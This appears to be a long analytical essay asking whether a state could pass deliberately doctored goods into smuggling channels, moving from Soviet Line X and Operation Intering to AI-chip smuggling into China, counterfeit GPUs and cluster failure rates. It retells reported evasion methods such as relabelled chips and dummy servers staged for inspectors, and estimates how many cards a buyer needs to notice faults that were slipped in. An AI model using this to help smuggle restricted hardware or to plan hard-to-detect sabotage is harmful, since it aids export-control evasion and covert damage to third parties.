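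Whether it would depends on what the goods are worth. Suppose a sound item is worth *V* to the buyer, a doctored one does damage *L*, and either costs *C*. Without any way to tell them apart, buying still makes sense as long as

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* > *C*.

If a sound item is worth twice its price and a doctored one does as much harm as a sound one does good, the buyer should stop buying once he believes that a quarter of the items are doctored. If a doctored item does a hundred times that much harm, he should stop at about half a percent. A rumor of tampering might therefore be enough to keep a suspect part out of a missile or a reactor, but probably not out of an office computer.

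If the buyer can sort good items from bad, doctoring mainly raises the price of each working item. In Crichton's example, a buyer finds that only one device in four works and throws away the other three, so he pays four times as much for each working device. But if the saboteur could have kept all four from him, getting even one that works leaves him better off than getting none. If only 1 percent of the items are doctored, sorting adds about 1 percent to the price, plus the cost of the tests.

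For Weiss's argument to hold, then, the buyer must depend on the channel, because a buyer with another source loses little by giving up the suspect one. Checking the goods must also cost more than it saves, because a buyer with a cheap, reliable test has no reason to give up the channel. But dependence also weakens Weiss's argument. The more a buyer needs the goods, the larger *V* is and the more suspicion he will tolerate before he rejects them. The Soviet Union was very dependent, by American accounts. *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, in the CIA's online reading room, reports that over 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western equipment and documents in the early 1980s. A buyer in that position would more likely have kept buying and checked the goods more carefully.

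The KGB veteran Mikhail Leontyev told The Moscow Times that the service checked its secret purchases thoroughly. He gave no details, but the claim is plausible. If each piece of hardware took one engineer two weeks to examine, the 8,000 pieces acquired in a typical year would keep about 330 engineers busy full time. That is a modest number for a program of this size, and Soviet design bureaus were taking many of the samples apart anyway. But running each piece for six months before anyone used it would have delayed the projects that needed the equipment.

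Thorough checks would not necessarily have caught doctored goods, and the buyers the FBI supplied accepted them for years. But if Leontyev is right, the KGB was used to testing what it bought, and news of tampering would probably have made it test more before it rejected goods wholesale.

The KGB also had reasons to trust much of what Line X had already collected. A machine that had run properly since 1975 had been tested for longer than any laboratory would test it. Most of the documents were unclassified, so Soviet researchers could have compared many of them with other published work. Suspicion would have fallen mostly on hardware and secret documents that had arrived recently.

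There is little direct evidence of how the Soviets reacted. In a 2004 column, William Safire writes that all the software the KGB had stolen became suspect, and that this stopped or delayed the work of thousands of technicians and scientists. He names no institute or project and gives no source for the number. If Weiss was right that the program went undetected, nobody tested his argument.

Operation Intering comes closer to a test, because its buyers did become suspicious. The FBI had tried to prevent this by shipping some goods unaltered, according to a Slashdot digest. It also once intercepted a $400,000 order of computer hardware from Proquip, a San Jose firm, and sent 6,000 pounds of sandbags instead. The digest gives no date for this, but if the sandbags arrived early in the operation, the buyers kept buying after an unmistakable sign of interference. Dorfman says the buyers' suspicions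 eventually forced the FBI to end the operation, but he doesn't describe them rejecting what they had bought elsewhere. When the operation ended, the FBI lost a source of information on what the Soviet bloc wanted.

### When distrust drives out sound goods

Suspicion could also harm buyers by driving honest suppliers out of the market. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In its used-car example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so with full information there would be plenty of trade.

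Now suppose the buyers cannot judge quality and the price is 1. Only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, and nobody will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of cars with a quality above 0.75 withdraw them, and the average car left is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

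The result depends on how much more the buyers value the cars than the sellers do. The average car on offer has a quality of half the price, so trade would have survived if buyers had valued the cars at more than twice their quality. Buyers of embargoed goods often want them badly and cannot make them at home, so an illicit market may survive a level of distrust that would end trade in used cars.

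A doctored shipment may fool the broker as well as his customer. Akerlof notes that when buyers and sellers have the same estimate of quality, trade continues at a price that reflects average quality. So if a saboteur slips doctored goods into the supply without the sellers' knowledge, suspicion should lower the price but need not drive sound goods off the market.

Suspicion could drive out smugglers of sound goods if those goods cost more to supply than worthless ones. Suppose a smuggler spends $100 to deliver a sound item, a swindler spends $20 on a worthless one, and a buyer would pay $130 for an item he knew to be sound. Once the buyer believes that more than about 23 percent of the items are worthless, he will offer less than $100. The smuggler then loses money on every sale and quits, while the swindler can still make a profit. Ordinary fraud would help a saboteur who wanted this result,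 because it also makes buyers distrustful.

Akerlof argues that guarantees, brand names, licensing and merchants skilled at judging quality can prevent the collapse. Some of these are weak in an illicit market, because no court will enforce a smuggler's guarantee and the manufacturer whose brand is on the box does not stand behind the sale. Reputation can still work, because a broker who wants more orders has a reason to replace bad goods. Buyers of smuggled goods sometimes insist on replacements, as the FSB did when a supplier's American microchips performed poorly.

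Inspection can help honest sellers too. Lecture notes from MIT pair Akerlof's result with a rough inverse, the full disclosure principle. If sellers can easily prove quality, those with the best goods will do so, then those with the next best, until buyers assume the worst of anyone who offers no proof. A smuggler can let a customer run a server before paying for it, but neither can easily prove that it contains no fault that will appear next year. Disclosure therefore reduces fear of sabotage much less than fear of fraud.

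Recent Chinese prices show how strong demand can be. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that after a crackdown and a customs freeze, five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chips tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Buyers have good reason to doubt the quality of old black-market servers, yet scarcity pushed the price up. These prices don't show how buyers respond to suspected sabotage, because nothing suggests that these buyers had a new reason to fear it. But if they are willing to pay that much, it would take a lot of distrust to stop them from buying.

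### Where else a suspicious buyer can turn

The Soviet bloc seems to have responded to its losses in the 1980s by changing suppliers rather than retreating. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) reports that in late 1991 the new Bulgarian defense minister, Dimitar Loudjev, discovered more than 200 Bulgarian companies operating abroad. Bulgaria had set them up in the late 1980s, at the KGB's request, to steal Western technology. The KGB was asking for more help from a country whose buyers the FBI had already fooled in Operation Intering. The article gives no reason for the request, which may have been a response to the expulsions of 1983 rather than to bad goods. Either way, the KGB was clearly still seeking stolen technology. kgbdocuments.eu's *Political and industrial-scientific espionage in the West* describes this kind of spying as a KGB priority from 1975 to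 1990.

Moscow's other choices were poor because export controls limited what it could buy legally, and domestic production was slow and far behind. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote that the Soviets trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had no supercomputer of their own. They were occasionally able to use a foreign one. Stephen Bryen, who ran technology security policy at the Pentagon, recalled finding several Soviet "students" running research projects on a supercomputer at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

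A buyer of AI chips today has more options. He can rent GPUs in a foreign data center without taking delivery of a chip, although the owner can then watch what he does or cut him off. Some firms can also get permission to buy restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes two that had it despite empty offices and unknown addresses. China is also promoting its own chips, but *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal* (Martindale, 2026) reports that they had not made smuggling unprofitable as of July 2026.

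Chinese officials' suspicion of American chips has not stopped the illicit trade in them. The country's Cyberspace Administration has called some American GPUs a security risk and asked whether they contain backdoors, or hidden means of access, for the US government. GamersNexus nevertheless found middlemen and repair shops openly doing business in banned GPUs. State-owned companies may not have been deterred either, since Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports banned chips at one of them. A backdoor is a different worry from a chip that fails, though, and a buyer who only wants computing power may not care about backdoors.

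In the same article, Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket." The company has an interest in playing smuggling down, but if it is right, Chinese developers as a whole depend much less on smuggled chips than Soviet weapons designers did on Line X, and would lose much less by giving them up.

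## How restricted AI chips reach China

Chinese companies want more American AI chips than they can legally buy, so they smuggle some and rent others in foreign data centers. The rules on which kinds of access are legal changed several times in 2025 and 2026.

### The rules in December 2026

The United States does not allow sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, but it is more lenient with the previous generation, Hopper. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, used to presume that it would refuse licenses for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Under the conditions printed in the Federal Register, a seller may ship at most half as many of a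 given chip to China as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Exporting an H100 or H200 to China without a license is still illegal.

The Chinese government was less keen on the arrangement than Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce official, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August Beijing began approving deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, one import license at a time. The US is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks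 Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

Nvidia then stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that licensed Hopper sales to China had totaled about $2.4 billion in the third quarter. A week earlier, Grunewald (2026) had estimated in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland under the new licenses. Together, these figures imply a price of $60,000 per chip, about twice what an H200 normally costs. Grunewald's estimate may be too low, or many of the chips may have gone to Chinese companies' data centers abroad.

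An earlier compromise, the H20, also failed. Nvidia designed this weaker chip to comply with the 2023 controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports.

In December 2026, a Chinese company cannot legally buy a Blackwell chip from an American supplier. It could buy an H200 only if both governments approved and Nvidia resumed sales.

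The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with a headquarters or parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

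### From the factory to the data center

A smuggled server usually starts as an authorized sale. In the largest American case, prosecutors say people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, arranged sales to a company in Southeast Asia, which then passed the servers on to China. Grunewald reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON. Its purchases would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

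Other smugglers use straw buyers, who order goods for someone else. The fullest description comes from Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation of a network that bought H100s and H200s. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. The chips went to several American warehouses, where workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN," a company that did not exist. The export papers listed the chips as generic computer parts. Bruchhausen had similarly shipped memory testers as "meters."

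Smugglers have to get servers past the maker's and the government's inspectors as well as customs. According to the Supermicro indictment, the group set up dummy servers for auditors to count after the real ones had gone to China. They allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The indictment also alleges that in December 2025 a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, helped stage the dummies and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers supposedly in storage (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

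The goods are then shipped, often through several jurisdictions and front companies, according to a source in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade records from 2023 to 2025. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

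Once the chips are in China, the secrecy mostly ends, because selling them there is legal. They trade on a grey market, outside the maker's authorized channels. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, summarizes 2024 reporting on this market. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Black-market buyers can pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

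Some of the final users are easy to identify. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of much larger contracts and through companies without credentials as suppliers. Ownership can be more complicated at commercial data centers. Grunewald describes Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

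### What defendants have admitted

Much of this detail comes from charges that prosecutors have yet to prove.

| Case | Alleged size | Pleaded guilty | Not convicted at last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in custody in December 2025 |
| Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Ting-Wei Sun | Yih-Shyan Liaw, who pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who had not appeared in court by October 2026 |
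| Arrests of March 2026 | Reportedly about 750 servers | Nobody | English, Kelly and Zheng; formal charges still undecided in May 2026 |

Hsu's plea covers exports and attempted exports of chips worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. That would have bought about 6,400 chips at about $25,000 each, the price implied by Epoch's other cases. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch counts only 1,776 chips as believed to have reached China. The relabeling is an allegation in the complaint against Gong, and Hsu's plea does not establish it.

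In the Supermicro case, Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw, who co-founded the company, and Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan, can still contest all of the allegations. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current leaders knew nothing of the scheme. The $2.5 billion figure exceeds the amount prosecutors have traced to China in detail. According to Epoch, the indictment explicitly traces $510 million of servers to China, shipped in April and May 2025, and says that "most" of what the Southeast Asian company ordered also went there.

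The third case was at a much earlier stage when Fortune (2026) reported on it in May, and the government had until June to decide on formal charges. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026), which retells Fortune's report, says the brokers allegedly used encrypted messages, front companies and intermediaries in other countries.

In early October, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

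### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the published totals are estimates built from cases and market reports. Most are given in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, because chips differ in power and a B200 has more than twice as much as an H100.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, made the first widely used smuggling estimate, which covers only 2024, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, and Epoch reports the central figure as about 140,000. Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Epoch's version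 of this model uses 2024 ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, gives about 120,000 chips.

Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its analysts estimated the trade from both ends and combined the results, giving more weight to the estimate of how many chips left lawful supply chains.

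For that estimate they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Then they scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. A simple version of the sum is

chips smuggled ≈ (alleged chips that arrived × accuracy of the reports) ÷ share of smuggling detected.

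If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips arrived, along with half of those allegedly missing from a company called Megaspeed and all the other reported chips, the total is about 190,000. Epoch assumes the reports are about 80 percent accurate, which lowers the count to 152,000. If investigators and reporters detect a quarter of all smuggling, the full total is about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation gives a similar figure for this side, 530,000. The total would be 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent and 190,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch's range for this side is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch based its guess of 25 percent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely comparable to smuggling.

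The other estimate starts with sales inside China and gives a median of 700,000. It uses CNAS's approach, adjusted for buyers who import chips without a broker. It is somewhat reassuring that the two estimates agree, but the evidence for both includes some of the same chips. Epoch's agreement with CNAS also provides little independent confirmation, because Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model.

Megaspeed is a doubtful entry in the case list. The nominally Singaporean company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited it late that year at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, though it has not said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If that is true, the simple sum above falls by almost a third, to about 430,000.

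Epoch estimates China's legally imported and domestically made computing power at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times the chips in its case list. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would then be about 35 percent of China's total, with a range of about 20 to 57 percent. Even the low end is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's "drop in the bucket," unless Nvidia is comparing smuggling with its worldwide sales. Epoch's median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power.

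C4ADS counted only what appeared in documents and did no modeling. Its 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million and the 56 university chips $1.7 million. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that comes to roughly 500 or 600 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch's median. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since the purchasing records cover six months and many documents do not name the chips inside a server. The data are useful mainly because they document purchases and routes individually and show that small deals continue alongside the billion-dollar ones.

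The newest estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, which each draw about 1.4 kilowatts including their share of the server and cooling. Blackwell chips do more work for the same power. The estimate covers most of another year of smuggling, which may explain part of the difference from Epoch's estimate.

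SemiAnalysis bases some of this on private data that it sells, but its public evidence comes from customs statistics. China reports receiving 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first. A server sent from Taiwan to Malaysia and then on to China counts as Taiwanese only in the Chinese figures. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is stronger evidence because ordinary office or web servers are worth far less. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026, but acknowledge that the category includes servers China may freely import.

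### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent restricted chips that stay outside China. A firm in Malaysia, for example, can buy the chips, install them in a local data center and sell computing time over the internet. Before November 2026, this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, so Epoch leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

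Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and built its business on renting computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, which would have made renting the chips close to owning them. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees.

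Renting chips abroad makes it hard to tell from a finished AI model whether anyone broke the law. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Grace Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer quoted there, says the training may have taken place outside China.

The November rule is meant to close this route. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that earlier controls depended on where a chip was, while the new rule also considers who uses it. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the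 Bureau's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

The effects were quick. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. If so, thousands of used chips could come onto the market just as the Chinese companies that rented them need replacements. Some of that demand will probably move to smugglers. But according to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

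### Knowledge of demand and access to the goods

A state that wanted to pass doctored chips into this trade would first need to know what the buyers want, which would be much easier than it was with Line X. The VPK's list covered thousands of items, whereas chip smugglers' customers mostly want a few standard Nvidia products. In mid-2025 the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after model on the Chinese market and was widely available. Buyers sometimes make their plans public. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts.

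It is harder to know who will get a particular chip. An entry on the Soviet list named the recipient, so the CIA could in principle have chosen a machine meant for a particular weapons laboratory. A standard H100 can go to a university, a chatbot company or the military, and brokers may resell it several times on the way. Procurement records help a little, though they cover only past purchases. C4ADS found that most of the institutions that bought the 56 chips had ties to China's government and defense industry.

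A saboteur's reach also depends on where in the supply chain they act. Dozens of sellers operate inside China, so a saboteur who controlled one would reach only a small share of the market. There may be far fewer channels nearer the manufacturer. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90 percent of the H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of alleged cases, though the real share is probably lower because investigators are more likely to notice large schemes. Still, whoever diverted the largest shipments could have passed doctored chips to many buyers, but could not have chosen which ones.

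Nvidia has access to all of its chips before they leave its supply chain, but it would be a risky partner for a secret operation.

American investigators have already intervened at several points in the trade. In Operation Gatekeeper they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Earlier, they had detained a shipment that the smugglers still hoped to receive, and Yuan allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get it back. The FBI, which had run Operation Intering, took part in the investigation.

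In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department released surveillance pictures that it says show Sun and a broker preparing the dummy servers in a warehouse. Inspectors had access to the building, but the servers they wanted to see were already in China. Nvidia's inspectors also visit customers. One Chinese order, worth $120 million, was so large that Nvidia's staff had to check the installation in person, according to a broker cited by Epoch.

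The American government had its best physical access to chips that were being sold legally. Licensed H200s passed through the United States for tariff collection and laboratory testing before they went to China. Tampering with them would have meant sabotaging a sale the government had approved, and Nvidia has now stopped making those sales.

The seizures are well documented, but none of these cases includes evidence that American agents altered a chip and let it continue to China. Such an operation may still have happened, since one like Intering would not appear in an indictment, and Intering stayed secret for decades. Arresting smugglers makes it harder, though, because smugglers must be free to deliver the altered chips.

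## Whether counterfeit and refurbished GPUs would hide deliberate faults

A state that slipped doctored chips into this trade would need their failures to look ordinary. Where fakes, worn cards and amateur repairs are common, someone whose only graphics card fails seems likely to blame a crooked seller before a foreign state. The operator of a large data center seems less likely to do so, because it buys different goods, records every failure and may already distrust American chips.

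### Fakes, worn cards and repairs

A relabelled card carries an older or weaker chip that someone has re-marked as a better one. A counterfeit imitates a GPU and may contain no working chip. A modified card has a genuine chip on a board that the chip's maker never built. Used and repaired cards are also genuine, though a dishonest seller may sell them as new.

Relabelled and counterfeit gaming cards are easy to find in China. HostZealot's *Fake RTX 4090s Exposed* (2025), a hosting company's blog post, describes a Chinese repairer who received four supposed Nvidia RTX 4090s. Three were older 3080s and 3090s with altered engravings, and each had cost the owner about 10,000 yuan ($1,394). Other fakes are cruder. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* describes a shop owner who bought a broken 4090 whose chip turned out to be plastic, with a production date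 of 2030. Zuhair's *Scammers Selling GPU & Memory-Less Graphics Cards In China* reports that a customer in Hong Kong paid about HK$13,000 for a card with no GPU on it.

Nobody has published a count of such fakes, but they were common enough that the police and Nvidia acted against them. Zuhair's *Chinese Police Detains Group Involved in Making Counterfeit GPUs* describes a raid on a group whose goods were worth about $2 million, and links the growth of the trade to cryptocurrency miners who sold off worn-out cards when their business crashed. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Ramps Up Battle Against Makers of Unlicensed GeForce Cards* reports that Nvidia also worked with JD.com, Douyin and other online retailers to remove fake cards from their listings.

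Modified cards are closer to the AI trade. Tech4Gamers' *Scammers In China Selling RTX 4090 Without AD102 GPU* reports that Chinese firms removed the GPU and memory chips from many RTX 4090 gaming cards and mounted them on new boards that fit AI servers. Scammers may be selling the leftover shells as complete cards.

The best evidence on repairs is a July 2025 Reuters report, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). About a dozen small companies were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s, which Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace in China. One firm in Shenzhen had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800), and had a room for 256 servers where it tested repairs under the customer's conditions. A second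 firm could repair up to 200 a month. Some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, and industry sources said failure rates were rising.

This repair trade is substantial but small relative to the number of chips. If all dozen firms were as busy as these two, they would repair 2,400 to 6,000 chips a month, less than 1 percent of Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power. The shops also seem more competent than "amateur" suggests.

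Used chips can be quite reliable if the buyer tests them first. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a data-center chip from 2018, that ran for a year. The team stress-tested the cards beforehand and rejected the weak ones. The cluster had 58 incidents that year, 50 of which needed only a reset. Eight parts were replaced, only one of them a GPU and the rest processors or network cards. A Chinese buyer who screened chips this way would have less reason to blame a wave of failures on age.

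### Gaming cards and data-center servers

Almost all of the documented fakes are gaming cards, which people buy one at a time, often from strangers. AI chips usually reach a data center inside a complete server. Invoices described by Tom's Hardware show that Sharetronic, a Chinese firm that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, or about $300,000 per server. A customer paying that much will at least turn the server on, which would immediately reveal a plastic chip.

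Relabelling is also easier to detect. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer worried that stickers on two H100 cards meant they were counterfeit or refurbished. The reply explained that the chip can prove its identity cryptographically. Such a check would expose an older chip sold as an H100, but it would not show how heavily a previous owner had used the chip.

The American smuggling cases also involve dummy servers and false labels, but the smugglers used these to deceive the authorities (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*; EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*). The buyers in China were supposed to get genuine equipment.

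Counterfeit servers are probably much rarer than counterfeit gaming cards, although cheated buyers may have kept quiet. A large operator would find wear and bad repairs a more believable explanation for faults than forgery. Wear and repair quality vary by degree, so the operator can compare its failures with the usual rate.

### How often GPUs normally fail

Large clusters often break down, even when every part is new and supported by the manufacturer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and hardware caused 78 percent of them. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200s over 55 days. Operators recorded 17 failures in that time, 10 of them GPU failures identified by an error code. The paper also cites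 Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s.

At IBM, about 2 percent of servers crashed in an average month and 5 percent in the worst, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says a Chinese team cut its cluster's daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by targeting recurring faults.

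The table converts these figures to a common scale, assuming eight GPUs in each server.

| Source | What it counts | Events per 100 GPUs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from any cause | 0.9 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | Unexpected interruptions from any cause | 1.4 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | GPU failures with an error code | 1.1 |
| IBM | Server crashes | 0.25 on average, 0.6 at worst |
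| BlueLM, after improvements | Hardware failures | 3 if the rate is per GPU, 0.4 if per server |
| Cao and colleagues, 128 used GPUs | GPUs replaced | 0.06 |

A job can be interrupted without a card being broken. *Leto* (2026) cites a ByteDance study in which restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a smaller study in which it resolved 73 percent. Clusters also differ in what breaks. At Meta, GPU memory was the most common cause of interruptions, at 23 percent. But *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Jha and colleagues, 2025) found memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware in two and a half years of data from another system. A buyer therefore has to learn the normal failure rate for his chips from his own machines rather than look it up.

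The Chinese repairers' experience suggests a higher failure rate than most in the table. Reuters' industry sources said that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If failures are spread evenly over time, between 1.7 and 4.2 percent of cards fail each month. A normal rate of 2 percent a month is therefore reasonable for heavily used cards in China, though high for a well-run cluster.

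### How many cards it takes to notice a change

Suppose that 2 percent of a buyer's cards normally fail in a month, and that he wants to know when the rate has gone up. He picks a number of failures, *c*, as his alarm. A normal month should set it off no more than 5 percent of the time (5 percent significance), and a month at the higher rate should set it off at least 80 percent of the time (80 percent power). If cards fail independently, the number of failures *X* among *n* cards follows a binomial distribution, and he needs the smallest *n* for which some *c* satisfies both

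P(*X* ≥ *c*) ≤ 0.05 when the rate is 2 percent, and

P(*X* ≥ *c*) ≥ 0.80 when it is the higher rate.

He needs about 1,470 cards and an alarm set at 39 failures to notice a rise to 3 percent. He would expect about 29 failures in a normal month and 44 at the higher rate, so the two rates would be easy to confuse in a smaller group. (The usual normal approximation to the binomial gives about 1,400 cards.) He needs only 35 cards and an alarm set at three failures to notice a rise to 12 percent.

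A rise in the failure rate that is hard to detect would also cost the operator little. On 1,470 cards, one extra percentage point means about 15 more repairs a month. At Shenzhen prices, those repairs would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 a month, for hardware worth about $37 million at $25,000 a card. Interrupted work could cost more than the repairs, but operators already plan for interruptions. IBM keeps about 10 percent of its servers in reserve, and Cui and colleagues estimate that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity. To do significant damage, a saboteur would have to raise the failure rate enough that a buyer with a few dozen cards would notice.

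Real buyers have a harder task than this calculation assumes. A new buyer does not know his normal failure rate, so he might compare suspect cards with a group he trusts. He would then need about 3,000 cards in each group to notice the difference between 2 and 3 percent. Normal rates also vary from month to month. If they sometimes reach 5 percent, as server crashes did at IBM, a rise to 3 percent would not stand out, but fewer than 100 cards would still be enough to tell 12 percent from 5.

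Ordinary failures also tend to group together, which makes false alarms more likely. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, though some of these exclusions were precautionary.

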